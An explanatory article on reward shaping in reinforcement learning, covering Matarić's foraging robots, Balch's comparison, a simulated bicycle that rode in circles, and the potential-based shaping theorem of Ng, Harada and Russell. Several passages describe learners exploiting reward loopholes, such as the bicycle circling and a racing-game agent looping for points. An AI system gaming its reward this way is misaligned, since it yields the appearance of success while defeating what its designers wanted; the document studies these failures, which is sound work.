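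Matarić holds that only knowing the relevant context beforehand eliminates such rewards, but that estimators achieve the same effect gradually, because a behaviour lasts long enough for them to add many small rewards. In this example the relevant context is the direction of travel. None of the four conditions includes it, so a robot wandering towards home and one wandering away from it have the same row in the table. The homing estimator adds the missing information through the reward, which is possible because Matarić already knew that distance from home is what matters for a robot with a puck.

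### Sensor errors and exploration

Matarić also argues that estimators make learning less sensitive to sensor errors. Suppose homing has brought the robot six steps closer to home when a faulty gripper reading makes it seem to have dropped its puck, which lowers homing's score by 5 points. If only events were rewarded, the score would fall from 50 to 45, below the scores of behaviours that had received no reward. With the same estimator as before, it would be 51, and further steps towards home would soon make up for the error.

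This protection depends on how reliable the estimator is. If one distance comparison in four is wrong, a step towards home still earns half a point on average. If half are wrong, it earns nothing on average, and the estimator only adds noise. Reliability was a concern with these robots because radio delays often made their estimates of their own position and of their distance from one another inaccurate. Occasional errors do little harm, but a consistent error, such as one caused by a misplaced beacon, would reward the robot for driving to the wrong spot.

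The third benefit Matarić claims is better exploration. A robot can waste a lot of time on what she calls thrashing, or repeatedly running unsuitable behaviours. Ending a behaviour when it stops making progress gives the robot a chance to try something else. She describes this as stopping for common-sense reasons instead of using an arbitrary internal clock. The contrast is a little too sharp, since the designer still has to choose a time limit. A limit that is too short will cut off a homing robot that has paused to let another pass, while a limit that is too long will leave the robot standing still with its puck. Her method still improves on a plain timer because it lets a behaviour continue as long as it is working.

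Neither estimator helps a robot that is searching undisturbed. The robot has no measure of progress, so it continues its current behavior until it finds a puck, it meets another robot, or its clock changes.

### What Matarić supplied in advance

The robots started with equal values for every behaviour in every condition, so the table itself contained no preference. Most of the knowledge was elsewhere. Before learning began, Matarić had supplied:

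- the four behaviours, including the rules for avoiding obstacles and moving away from other robots
- the four questions that defined the conditions
- the reflexes for grasping, dropping and avoiding, and the situations that triggered them
- the beacons, the location of home and a way of detecting other robots by radio
- a memory of where the pucks were, so that a robot could return to the pile
- the subgoals, and whether reaching each one should raise or lower the score
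- the two measures of progress and their activation conditions
- the sizes of the rewards and the time allowed without progress.

She had also already written a foraging program by hand for a different group of robots. It listed 32 combinations of five yes-or-no conditions and gave the right behaviour for each. She used her experience with it to work out the best policy for the learning robots, which gave her a standard to score them against when testing the method. But she could also choose the conditions, events and estimators already knowing what the robots needed to learn.

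Each robot still had to learn which of four behaviours to choose in each of 16 conditions. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways of doing this, but a robot can work on each condition separately, so it has only 64 pairs of condition and behaviour to try. Matarić says a robot should in theory be able to explore these quickly, but it cannot choose which conditions it meets, and other robots often interrupt it before it has learned much about the behaviour it is trying.

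Matarić acknowledged relying on this knowledge. In her 1996 summary, she wrote that reinforcement learning methods include knowledge implicitly in the reward function, often in an ad hoc way, and that noisy and inconsistent worlds make such knowledge necessary. She proposed a more orderly way to include it.

The same summary describes a second task, in which two six-legged robots learned to push a long box towards a light. As in the foraging task, the robots added up rewards from events and progress estimators, and switched behaviours when an event occurred or progress stopped. But Matarić replaced wandering, homing, dispersion and resting with pushing, pausing and turning, and the robots needed whiskers to feel the box, heat sensors to locate the light and communication to coordinate their pushing.

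## What the foraging experiment showed and what it could not separate

Matarić tested the foraging robots under three reward schemes, and they learned more of the policy she wanted with each kind of reward she added. The full combination worked on real robots in 15 minutes. The experiment can't show which part of the combination was responsible for the improvement, because she changed more than one thing at a time.

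### Sixty runs of fifteen minutes

Matarić collected 20 runs for each scheme on four robots and found no significant differences between individual robots. She made each run 15 minutes long because most runs had settled after about 10, apart from a few conditions that rarely came up.

| Reward | Learning rule | Share of the best policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck, and nothing else | Q-learning | At most a third |
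| All five events | Adding up rewards | About 60% on average |
| All five events and both progress estimators | Adding up rewards | At least two thirds |

The score is the share of conditions in which the robot's table matched the best policy, which she had worked out by hand. She decided against timing how long the robots took to converge, because a robot can learn about a condition only when it encounters that condition, which depends on what the other robots are doing, and because noise keeps some of the values changing indefinitely.

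A table filled in at random would agree with the best policy in 4 of the 16 conditions on average. Wandering is the right choice in 6 conditions, so a robot that always wandered would score 37.5%, even though it would bring pucks home only by accident. The robots with the delivery reward therefore scored no better than a fixed rule that ignores every sensor. They had still learned something, because they got the same few conditions right in every run, and these were the ones with immediate and reliable reward. A robot earns the delivery reward by driving home with a puck, and in four conditions it is carrying a puck while away from home. Those four conditions are a quarter of the table, which is consistent with the robots scoring at most a third.

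The gap between the other two schemes may be small. Sixty percent of 16 conditions is 9.6 and two thirds is about 10.7, so the estimators may have added only one condition, although the phrase "at least" means the gain could be larger.

### What the robots learned quickly and slowly

Matarić also checked how many tries each pair of condition and behaviour took to settle, whether it settled on the right answer, and whether it stayed there.

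Every pair that involved carrying a puck settled quickly, and the values tended not to oscillate. Radio delays often made the estimators wrong, so this is good evidence for her claim that estimators can tolerate a fair amount of sensor error. Without the estimators, the robots kept wandering and grasping for too long and were slow to learn when to go home.

Finding pucks took longer to learn in every case. No progress estimator covered an undisturbed search, so a robot could correctly wander for a long time before receiving any reward, and obstacles, other robots and nightfall kept interrupting it. The values for these conditions fluctuated at first because the robot had little information to distinguish the alternatives.

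This contrast is in some ways better evidence for progress estimators than the comparison between schemes, because it comes from the same robots using the same learning rule in the same runs. The robots learned the conditions that had an estimator for the current task more quickly than the others. But searching for pucks is also harder than driving to a known place, so some of the delay would probably have remained whatever the reward.

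Other conditions came up so rarely that the robots seldom got the chance to try all four behaviours in them. Matarić's example is nightfall while a robot is carrying a puck and avoiding another robot. Four of the 16 conditions combine carrying a puck with being at home, and these make up a quarter of the score even though the reflex for dropping pucks ends them almost at once.

In two conditions the values never settled because more than one behavior worked well. When a robot without a puck is close to another robot, any movement away earns a reward, so homing and wandering often work as well as dispersion.

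Matarić tested groups of three and four robots, and the larger group learned more slowly under all three schemes. Q-learning with the delivery reward got worse fastest. Conditions without a puck suffered more than those with one, again because no progress estimator applied to them directly. However, the robots learned dispersion faster and more accurately in a crowd, because they had many chances to practise it.

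### One learned table beside the best policy

Matarić printed the final table of one robot that had both the event rewards and the estimators. The highest-valued behaviour in the table matches the best policy in 15 of the 16 conditions (94%). This is well above two thirds, so the table presumably comes from one of the better runs.

The mismatch occurs by day, when the robot has a puck, is away from home and is near another robot. The best policy is to go home, but the robot had given wandering a value of 100, homing 95, dispersion 45 and resting 40.

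Both estimators are active in this condition, and one of them penalises homing whenever the other robot is in the way. Wandering earns a reward for steering the robot away from its neighbour, and a second reward whenever the new heading happens to point towards home. The total rewards for homing and wandering can easily end up close together, and one lucky delivery while wandering could put wandering ahead.

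Matarić gives a similar explanation for dispersion and homing. She says both earn rewards when a robot carrying a puck meets another robot, and adds that only a measure of progress that minimises travel time would remove the effect. In this table, though, wandering is the behaviour that competes with homing, and dispersion ended below its starting value of 50.

The same robot made the right choice in the same situation at night, with homing at 100 and wandering at 45. The estimators work the same way by day and by night, so the overlap between them can't be the whole explanation. The robot must also have had different experiences in the two conditions. Once wandering was ahead, the robot would have returned to homing only after wandering had lost more than 5 points.

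In practice, the robot probably brought home only slightly fewer pucks because of this mistake. The condition ends as soon as the two robots separate, and this robot then goes home, whether it is day or night. But the score counts the mistake as heavily as failing to take a puck home when no other robot is in the way.

### Several changes at once

Matarić ran only three of the six possible combinations of reward and learning rule.

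| Reward | With Q-learning | With adding up rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | Tested | Not tested |
| Five events | Not tested | Tested |
| Five events and two estimators | Not tested | Tested |

Moving from the delivery reward to the event rewards therefore changed both the reward and the learning rule. Summing delivery rewards would probably have done as badly as Q-learning did, because summing passes no credit back to earlier conditions. Running Q-learning with all the events and estimators would have been more useful, because it would have tested Matarić's claim that her rewards would speed up any reinforcement learning method.

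Adding the estimators did not change the learning rule, but an estimator both rewards progress and ends stalled behaviours, and either effect could have raised the score. Matarić credits the estimators with eliminating thrashing, which suggests that ending behaviours mattered a good deal. She could have separated the two effects by testing an estimator that ended stalled behaviours but gave no reward.

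Matarić wrote both the rewards and the best policy used to score the robots, so the more of her rewards a robot received, the more we would expect its table to look like hers. The score is therefore a fair test of whether the rewards convey a policy, but a weaker test of whether the robots forage well. Some of her policy's choices are also debatable. Under her policy, a robot without a puck at night should go home if it is alone but wander if another robot is near. A robot that went home in both cases would lose a point for a sensible choice.

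Pucks delivered per minute would have been an external measure of the kind that Hoar, Wyatt and Hayes later recommended. Matarić tested her hand-made policy against alternatives before adopting it. In her 1996 summary, she also mentions comparing the learned foraging with a hard-wired program, but gives no figures.

She discarded the runs in which a sensor failed persistently. This was reasonable, because a run with a broken gripper does not test a reward scheme, but it limits the finding about noise to intermittent errors. Discarding them may also have favoured the progress estimators. The estimators depend on position and radio readings throughout a trip, whereas the delivery reward depends on recognising home at the end, so a lasting fault could do more damage to the scheme that includes the estimators.

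### Pushing a box and giving way

Simsarian and Matarić published the box-pushing experiment with two six-legged robots in 1995. Matarić (1997) reports that both robots learned the desired policy in over 85% of trials, in 7.3 minutes on average.

The box was too large for either robot to push to the light alone, and neither could sense the other or tell which way the box was facing. The robots therefore shared their sensor readings by radio and took turns in control. The robot in control chose an action for itself and another for its partner. With 25 combined sensor states and 25 pairs of actions, each robot had a table of 625 values.

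The reward came from changes in the direction and distance of the light. An action earned a reward if it left the robot facing the light and a punishment if it left the robot facing away. Both robots computed the same reward from the shared readings, so neither had to work out whose push had moved the box.

The 7.3 minutes amounted to about 40 trials. If each trial was one joint action, a robot tried at most 40 of its 625 entries, or about 6%. It could learn from so few attempts only because it received a reward signal as soon as each action ended, and because many of the 25 states must have been rare or unimportant. Matarić notes that turning towards the light is simple for a robot without a box. Most of the difficulty was in coordinating two robots, and she solved that largely by having them share readings and take turns.

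This second success suggests that the method does not depend on foraging. The progress reward's contribution is less clear, because Matarić reports no comparison with robots rewarded only when the box reached the light.

Matarić also returned to the interference that had slowed the foraging robots. Four robots had to learn when to give way to one another and when to broadcast the location of pucks. Neither rule benefits the robot that follows it, and giving way can delay its own reward. Matarić therefore had nearby robots share rewards by radio, so that a robot that gave way received part of the benefit when the other reached its goal. All four learned the desired rules in over 90% of trials, taking 20 to 25 minutes on average. This time she also measured how long the group took to collect a fixed number of pucks, and found that the new rules shortened it.

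### Could the delivery reward have taught the earlier steps?

Matarić argues that Q-learning couldn't do its intended job here of passing value back from a delivery to the steps that led to it. What happens to a robot depends on the other robots, and its four conditions leave out most of what they are doing, so she sees no useful order in its behaviours for discounting to exploit. She adds that the robot needs a purely reactive policy, which chooses from the present condition alone, and that such a policy gains nothing from discounting.

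The point about reactive policies is weak, because Q-learning uses discounted future reward to find exactly this kind of policy.

Her point about order is better, but too strong. A robot has to find a puck before it can deliver one. Suppose we count only the next delivery, and holding a puck is worth 1 because the robot then takes it home. With γ = 0.9, wandering until it finds a puck is worth 0.9 to an undisturbed robot. If it first drives home empty-handed, it has to leave again before it can search, so that choice is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Q-learning would therefore correctly give wandering the higher value.

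Now suppose that nine out of ten stretches of wandering end in an interruption that leaves the robot no further on. The value V of wandering is then:

V = 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × V)

This gives V ≈ 0.47, while driving home first is worth 0.9² × V, or about 0.38. Wandering is still worth more, but the gap has fallen from 0.17 to 0.09. The robot would have very few useful attempts from which to estimate that gap in 15 minutes, because most of its attempts would achieve nothing. The proof that Q-learning converges also assumes that each outcome of an action in a given state has a fixed probability, which isn't true here because the other robots are learning and changing their behaviour.

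So there was some order for Q-learning to find, but Matarić's robots had little chance of finding it in the time they had. They needed a much longer run, which is easier to arrange in a simulator.

### The same comparison with one learning rule

Balch (1999), in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, used Q-learning with every reward he compared and measured how many objects the robots delivered. This removed two of the main problems with the earlier comparison. With enough training, teams rewarded only for deliveries did as well as teams that also received Matarić's kind of intermediate rewards.

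The task was a little harder. Teams of one to eight simulated robots had to collect 40 red and blue objects and put them in the bin of the matching colour. Each robot chose among six ready-made behaviours, such as wandering, approaching a red object or taking it to the red bin. Nine yes-or-no features described its situation, including whether it could see an object of each colour. With 512 possible situations and six behaviours, each robot had 3,072 values to learn, 48 times as many as Matarić's robots had.

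Balch compared three rewards:

- A local reward went only to the robot that made a delivery.
- A global reward went to every robot whenever any of them made one.
- A shaped reward paid for picking up and delivering objects and for carrying them towards the bin, and punished dropping them elsewhere or carrying them away from it.

He left out the estimator for avoiding other robots because all six behaviours already included avoidance.

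The robots trained for 300 ten-minute trials in each of five random environments. Those with the shaped reward settled on a policy soonest, but by the end they delivered about as many objects as those with the local reward. Neither group differed significantly from the best team Balch had programmed by hand. The global reward gave the worst results, which is unsurprising, since a robot could earn it while doing nothing useful.

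Balch also tested the local reward on real robots, with 20 objects in a smaller arena. With random policies, a single robot delivered an average of 0.2 objects in ten minutes. After he trained the policy in simulation and copied it back to the robot, the average rose to 8.4. For two robots, it rose from 0.4 to 14.6. A reward for delivery alone was enough to teach the robots to find an object, pick it up, carry it and drop it in the right place.

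These results are evidence against the idea that Q-learning can't find a useful order in foraging, but they don't show that it would have worked on Matarić's robots. Balch's robots had 300 ten-minute trials, or 50 hours, which is 200 times the length of one of her runs, and they could see the objects they were looking for. He also gave them a negative reward at every step without a success, because Q-learning converges faster that way, so even his plain delivery reward included some help from the designer. Because the robots chose a behaviour at every step, his experiment could not test whether ending stalled behaviours is useful.

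The shaped reward also produced the least varied teams at all but one team size, which Balch attributes to its more uniform guidance. This did no harm in foraging, where teams of more similar robots performed better. In his soccer experiments, more varied teams performed better, so steering every robot towards the same behaviour could make a team worse at a task that needs different roles.

Balch generally prefers rewards based directly on performance because they apply more widely and contain less of the programmer's bias. He recommends shaped rewards when learning has to be quick, as it did for Matarić's robots.

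## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and the rule for safe shaping

Balch rewarded his robots for carrying an object towards its bin and penalized them for carrying it away. When Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen taught a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it rode in circles. In 1999, a year after that work appeared, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which shaping rewards can never make such a loop better than finishing the task. Shaping rewards that follow their rule don't change which policy is best, but a learner can still take a very long time to find that policy.

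### Five hundred falls

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had their learner keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. According to a 2026 paper on bicycle control by Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and one neural network balanced the bicycle while another steered it.

The learner first had to keep the bicycle balanced. Randløv (1998) describes this task in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article for Danish readers on how to teach a computer to ride a bicycle. At each time step, the learner received five numbers: the angle at which the bicycle leaned, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars and the speed at which they were turning. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight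 to one side. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over, after which the simulator put the bicycle back at the start.

Such a rare signal makes credit assignment hard. In Randløv's example, the learner turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back again, and the bicycle falls, but nothing shows which turn caused the fall. Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that keeps a fading trace of each recent choice. When the punishment arrives, the algorithm adjusts the estimated value of every choice in proportion to its trace, so it adjusts the choices just before the fall the most.

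The longest of the first 151 rides in one run covered 7 metres. Later the bicycle stayed up for 30 to 40 metres at a time. Randløv stopped the training when the learner could balance for 1,000 seconds, which took an average of about 500 falls across 40 learners. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) reports 1,700 practice rides for a reinforcement learning approach that still could not ride in a straight line. The two figures may refer to different versions of the task. Cook's own controller had only two artificial neurons and could ride in any chosen direction, so the skill may be fairly simple once found.

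Randløv argued that a person training such a learner does not need to know the right action in any situation, and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. This fairly describes the balancing reward, because anyone can tell that a bicycle has fallen over. But she and Alstrøm had also chosen the five measurements and written the equations of the simulated bicycle, with a vertical front fork to keep them simple. Riding to the goal required more from them, because a punishment for falling carries no information about where to go, and a bicycle wandering at random is very unlikely to reach a particular spot a kilometre away.

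### Pay for approaching, no charge for leaving

A set of online notes from 2021, also titled *Reward Shaping* like Wiewiora's article, gives the usual explanation for the circling. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for making progress towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so riding in circles earned more reward than reaching the goal.

Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A straight ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and then ends. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle with a radius of 10 metres, off to one side of the goal, it gets 20 metres nearer during one half of each lap and 20 metres farther away during the other half, so it earns 20 points a lap. After 50 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres, it has earned as much as it would from the straight ride, and it can keep earning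 points indefinitely.

Riding in a circle yields only about a third as much reward per metre as riding straight, so a learner that discounts the future heavily enough would still do better to ride straight if it could. But a learner that has only just mastered balancing may find it easier to hold a steady curve than a line to a distant point, and the circles provide regular reward in the meantime.

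Accounts differ on where the bicycle circled. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, describe it as riding round the goal, while others put the circles near the start. The reward makes the start much more likely. A bicycle circling with the goal exactly at the centre never gets any nearer to it, so it earns nothing. It earns a little if the goal is inside the circle but off-centre, and if the goal is outside the circle, it earns reward for the circle's full diameter on every lap.

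Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a version of the story in which the bicycle gets an extra reward for staying balanced. These rewards add up until they outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, and the bicycle circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. This could certainly happen, since a reward for every second upright accumulates even if the bicycle makes no progress. But Randløv's article describes a punishment for falling, which does not grow while the bicycle stays up.

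Loops like these also occur with rewards that existed before the learner, such as the points in a game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

### When a smaller charge is not enough

The obvious fix is to penalize riding away from the goal, but the size of the penalty matters. In the corridor, suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each step away from it. If it steps forward and then back, it ends where it started with a net reward of 0.5.

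Discounting changes the exact amounts. Take γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 1 and a learner one step from the goal. If it finishes, it earns 1 for the step and 1 for the goal, 2 in total. If it steps back, steps forward again and keeps doing this for ever, its return V satisfies:

V = −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × V

This gives V = 0.4 / 0.19, or about 2.11, so the best policy for the combined reward is to walk up to the goal and never enter it. A goal reward of 1.2 would be enough to make finishing worthwhile here. But with γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth about 24.6 and the goal reward would have to exceed 23.6, because a small recurring gain is worth more to a learner that gives more weight to the future.

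Matarić's foraging robots would not have gone wrong in quite this way, because they chose among whole behaviours and added up the rewards for each. A robot therefore could not plan to lose ground in order to regain it, and the rule that ended stalled behaviours would have cut off a long retreat. The uneven rewards would instead have given a robot wandering with a puck half a point for every two steps that cancelled out, so a long, aimless walk could have scored higher than a short drive home.

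### Paying for the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults in shaping to rewards of this kind and showed how to avoid them. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), which they call its potential. Whenever the learner moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

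where γ is the discount factor. The theorem applies to any Markov decision process, meaning a task in which the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. It guarantees that any policy that is best for the combined reward is also best for the original task, and the reverse.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path. If the learner passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it collects

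[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term, which is why mathematicians speak of a telescoping sum. After n steps, only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the scores stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀) whichever path the learner took. The average over random outcomes is therefore also −Φ(s₀). Shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by this same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

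Suppose γ = 0.9, the learner starts three steps from the goal, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The potential is then −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. On the direct route, the learner earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 for its first step, 1.1 for its second and 1 for its third. Discounted, these add up to 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3.

If it steps forward and back forever, it earns 1.2 for each step forward and 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 for each step back. The first pair of steps is worth 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and each later pair is worth 0.81 times the one before, so the total is 0.57 / (1 − 0.81) = 3.

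| Shaping reward collected from three steps away, γ = 0.9 | +1 nearer, −0.5 farther | Potential equal to minus the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight to the goal | 2.71 | 3 |
| Stepping forward and back for ever | 2.89 | 3 |
| Standing still for ever | 0 | 3 |

With the potential, the returns of the three differ only by the goal reward. That reward arrives on the third step and has a discounted value of 0.81 at the start, so going straight has a return of 3.81 and the other two have 3. The learner still gets useful guidance at once, because its first step forward earns 1.2, while a step back from the start would earn −0.6.

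The cancellation resembles the one in Matarić's homing estimator, which could give the same total reward for every complete route home. But her robots did not discount, and for a learner that does, equal and opposite rewards do not quite cancel. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) stresses that the shaping reward must use the same γ as the learner. If the formula used 1 and the learner used 0.9, each step toward the goal would earn 1 and each step away −1, and the direct route would collect 2.71 against 0.53 for shuttling. That difference helps if the designer is right about where the goal is. If a better goal lies in the other direction, it could draw the learner to the wrong one, which potential-based shaping with the learner's own γ cannot do.

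The scores of final states also need care. When an attempt stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) has no more time to shrink, so it must already be zero. The designer can ensure this by giving every final state, including failures, a score of 0. Suppose instead that the designer adds 10 to every score, so that the start has 7 and the goal has 10. Suppose also that a bicycle that crashes keeps the score of the place where it fell. A crash one step short of the goal then earns 0.9² × 9 − 7 = 0.29 in shaping reward. Reaching the goal earns 0.9³ × 10 − 7, which is also 0.29, while riding forever earns −7. A learner that could not yet reach the goal would therefore earn more by crashing near it than by continuing to ride.

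### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only additions that are safe in every task. Any other addition may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

The reason is easiest to see in a task without chance, where every route leads to the same final state. Suppose that, from each state s, a shaping reward F gives the same discounted total W(s) on every route to the end. A learner that steps from s to s′ then collects a total of F(s, s′) + γW(s′), which must equal W(s). So F(s, s′) = W(s) − γW(s′), which is the theorem's formula with Φ = −W. A shaping reward that does not fit the formula must therefore give different totals on two routes from the same state. The task's own rewards could then favor the route with the smaller shaping total by less than the difference between the two totals, and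 the learner would choose the worse route.

This argument works only if we can choose the rest of the task. In a particular task, a shaping reward that does not fit the formula may be harmless. In the corridor, for example, if the goal reward is 10 and γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 for a step nearer the goal and −0.5 for a step away does no harm, because finishing from the last cell is worth 11 and shuttling back and forth is worth 2.11. A designer who knows these numbers can check that the reward is harmless, but the theorem is more useful to one who does not know how the world will respond to the learner, which is the usual reason for using reinforcement learning.

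*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also allows multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, which does not change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) addressed the narrower case of one given task, describing every change to the reward that preserves its best policies.

### Subgoals under the same rule

Ng and colleagues described how to build potentials from subgoals as well as distances. In foraging, a subgoal potential would give the robot a reward for picking up a puck and later deduct that reward.

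If every state in which the robot holds a puck has a score of 5 and every other state has a score of 0, then with γ = 0.9 the robot earns 4.5 for picking up a puck, loses 0.5 for each step it carries the puck, and loses 5 for letting go. A robot that picks up a puck and drops it on the next step ends up, after discounting, with 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. This closes the loophole that Matarić's event rewards left for pucks already at home. The robot also loses 5 when it delivers a puck, but this cancels what it gained earlier in the trip, leaving only the delivery reward.

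The potential has to be a function of the state, so the state must show whether the robot has reached the subgoal. This is easy when the subgoal is holding a puck, because a sensor in the gripper detects it. A bonus for having passed through a certain doorway is harder, because the robot's position a minute later doesn't show whether it went through. The designer would have to add a record of that to the state, which makes the table larger.

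Mirchandani and colleagues prevented loops differently. Their agent follows written instructions in a simulated grid of rooms, and it receives a bonus for completing a simpler instruction relevant to the main one, such as going to the red ball before putting it next to a key. It can earn each bonus only once per attempt. When an attempt succeeds, their program scales up the bonuses to undo the discounting and subtracts them from the final reward, so that success is worth what it was without them. The agent keeps the bonuses from a failed attempt, so they have to be small compared with the reward for succeeding.

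### The same help from the starting values

Shaping with a potential adds the same total to every path. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for Q-learning, this shaping has exactly the same effect as writing the potential into the table of Q-values before learning starts.

He compared two learners. One has an ordinary starting table and receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping reward, but each of its starting entries is higher by Φ(s), the potential of the state. Both then go through the same experience, taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′. Q-learning moves an entry in proportion to its error, which is the new evidence minus the old entry. For the first learner the error is

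r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

The second learner has no F, but its entry for s is higher by Φ(s) and its entries for s′ are higher by Φ(s′). Its error is therefore

r + γ·[max_b Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These two expressions are equal, so both tables change by the same amount. They still differ by exactly Φ(s), and the argument applies again at the next step.

In the three-step example with α = 0.5, the first learner's entry for "forward" starts at 0 and rises to 0.6 after one step. The second learner's entry starts at −3 and moves halfway to 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, reaching −2.4, which is also a rise of 0.6.

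The two learners also behave identically, as long as they choose actions by the differences between a state's entries, not their absolute size. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest entry, taking it except for occasional random actions, and the common method of making actions with higher entries more probable. He therefore advised designers who use a table to fill it with the potential and leave the reward alone. He thought shaping might still help when the states are continuous, as they are for a bicycle, and no table has an entry for each one.

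His result shows that a designer's potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is, which experience then corrects. The guess can be wrong without doing permanent harm, but the learner has to spend time correcting it.

### A safe reward that traps the learner

Minus the distance worked well three steps from the goal, but it works very badly in a corridor of a hundred cells with the same discount factor of 0.9.

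At a distance of d steps from the goal, a step forward earns 0.1d + 0.9 and a step back earns 0.1d − 0.9, so both rewards are positive beyond nine steps. Fifty steps away, the learner earns 5.9 for going forward and 4.1 for going back. If its table starts at zero and it always takes the action with the highest entry, the first direction it tries in a cell gets a positive value and is chosen over the untried one. A learner that first tries going back in some cell will return from the cell behind, go back again, and keep moving between the two cells forever.

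This can happen in any of 90 cells, with an even chance in each, so the learner will almost certainly get stuck near the start. The same learner mastered this corridor quickly with shaping rewards of 1 and −1, which break the rule, and eventually learned it even with the goal reward alone.

This does not contradict the theorem, because going forward is still the best policy for the combined reward. The learner would discover this if it tried both directions in every cell, and only its way of choosing actions stops it from doing so. Occasional random actions would free it, but it might need them at many points along the corridor.

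Wiewiora's equivalence explains the problem. A learner with this potential behaves as if its value table started at −99 in the second cell and −50 in the middle of the corridor, although the true values all lie between 0 and 1. Any action it tries turns out better than expected, so it keeps repeating that action instead of trying others. Wiewiora warned of this danger in tasks where the learner has to reach a goal. The time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high, results that fall short of them push the learner towards untried actions, and in a deterministic environment the time grows only polynomially.

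The best potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return from each state under the best policy. In the corridor, its value is 0.9^(d−1) at d steps from the goal and 0 at the goal. A correct step then gives a total reward of 0, including the last step, where a shaping reward of −1 cancels the goal reward of 1. A step back always gives a negative total reward, from −0.19 next to the goal to just below 0 at the far end.

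How well even this potential works depends on the starting values. If every entry starts at zero, a correct step leaves its entry at zero, the same as the entry for the untried step back, so the learner cannot yet tell which is better. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in a grid of 25 by 25 cells with the optimal value function as the potential, learning was fastest when the entries started slightly below zero, but not below the smallest loss for a wrong step. The first correct action in a state then raises its entry above all the others. Since the starting values aren't always easy to adjust, the paper also examines ways to adjust the potential instead.

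According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), Dann and colleagues showed in 2022 that for learners that sometimes act at random, learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential. In the same year, Gupta and colleagues proved that certain forms of shaping make learning more efficient for learners that build a model of their world.

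### How far ahead the learner has to look

Adam Laud (2004) explains learning speed differently in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, his thesis under Gerald DeJong. He attributes it to the reward horizon, the delay between taking an action and being able to judge its value accurately.

In the corridor with a single reward at the end, the learner can judge a step from the last cell immediately. To judge a step from the first of a hundred cells, it has to account for everything that happens until it reaches the goal, at least a hundred moves later. A subgoal every ten cells would shorten this horizon to about ten moves. If every step earned a reward that reflected its real worth, the horizon would be one move, and the learner could find the best action by trying each one once, at least when outcomes aren't random.

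Laud argued that the purpose of shaping is to shorten this horizon. With a short horizon, a learner can concentrate on the places that matter instead of exploring a large part of its world before it can trust any decision. He tested the theory on a grid in which moves had uncertain results and on a simulated two-legged walker that had to maximise its average speed. Learning was faster with a shorter horizon, as he had predicted. On the walker, shaping let a conventional learning algorithm find a good gait despite many states and actions with uncertain effects.

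Laud uses the term "opportunity value" for the difference in value between the state an action leads to and the state the learner was in. Using it as the shaping reward always reduces the horizon to one and leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential-based formula makes the same kind of comparison when Φ is the optimal value function, so Laud and Ng's group reach the same ideal in different ways.

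The learner in the hundred-cell corridor failed despite its short horizon. Fifty steps from the goal, a learner that has tried both directions can already tell which is better from the rewards of 5.9 and 4.1. The starting values and the amount of random exploration determine whether it tries both, and the horizon determines how soon it can compare them once it has.

### What the designer still has to decide

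The formula specifies how to reward progress once a designer has chosen a measure of it. The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless or misleading one. In the hairpin corridor, where a wall separates the start from the goal, a designer could set the potential to minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The best policy would stay the same, but the learner would start with values that rank the dead end beside the goal as almost the best place to be. It would have to correct those values cell by cell before it walked away from the goal to get round the wall.

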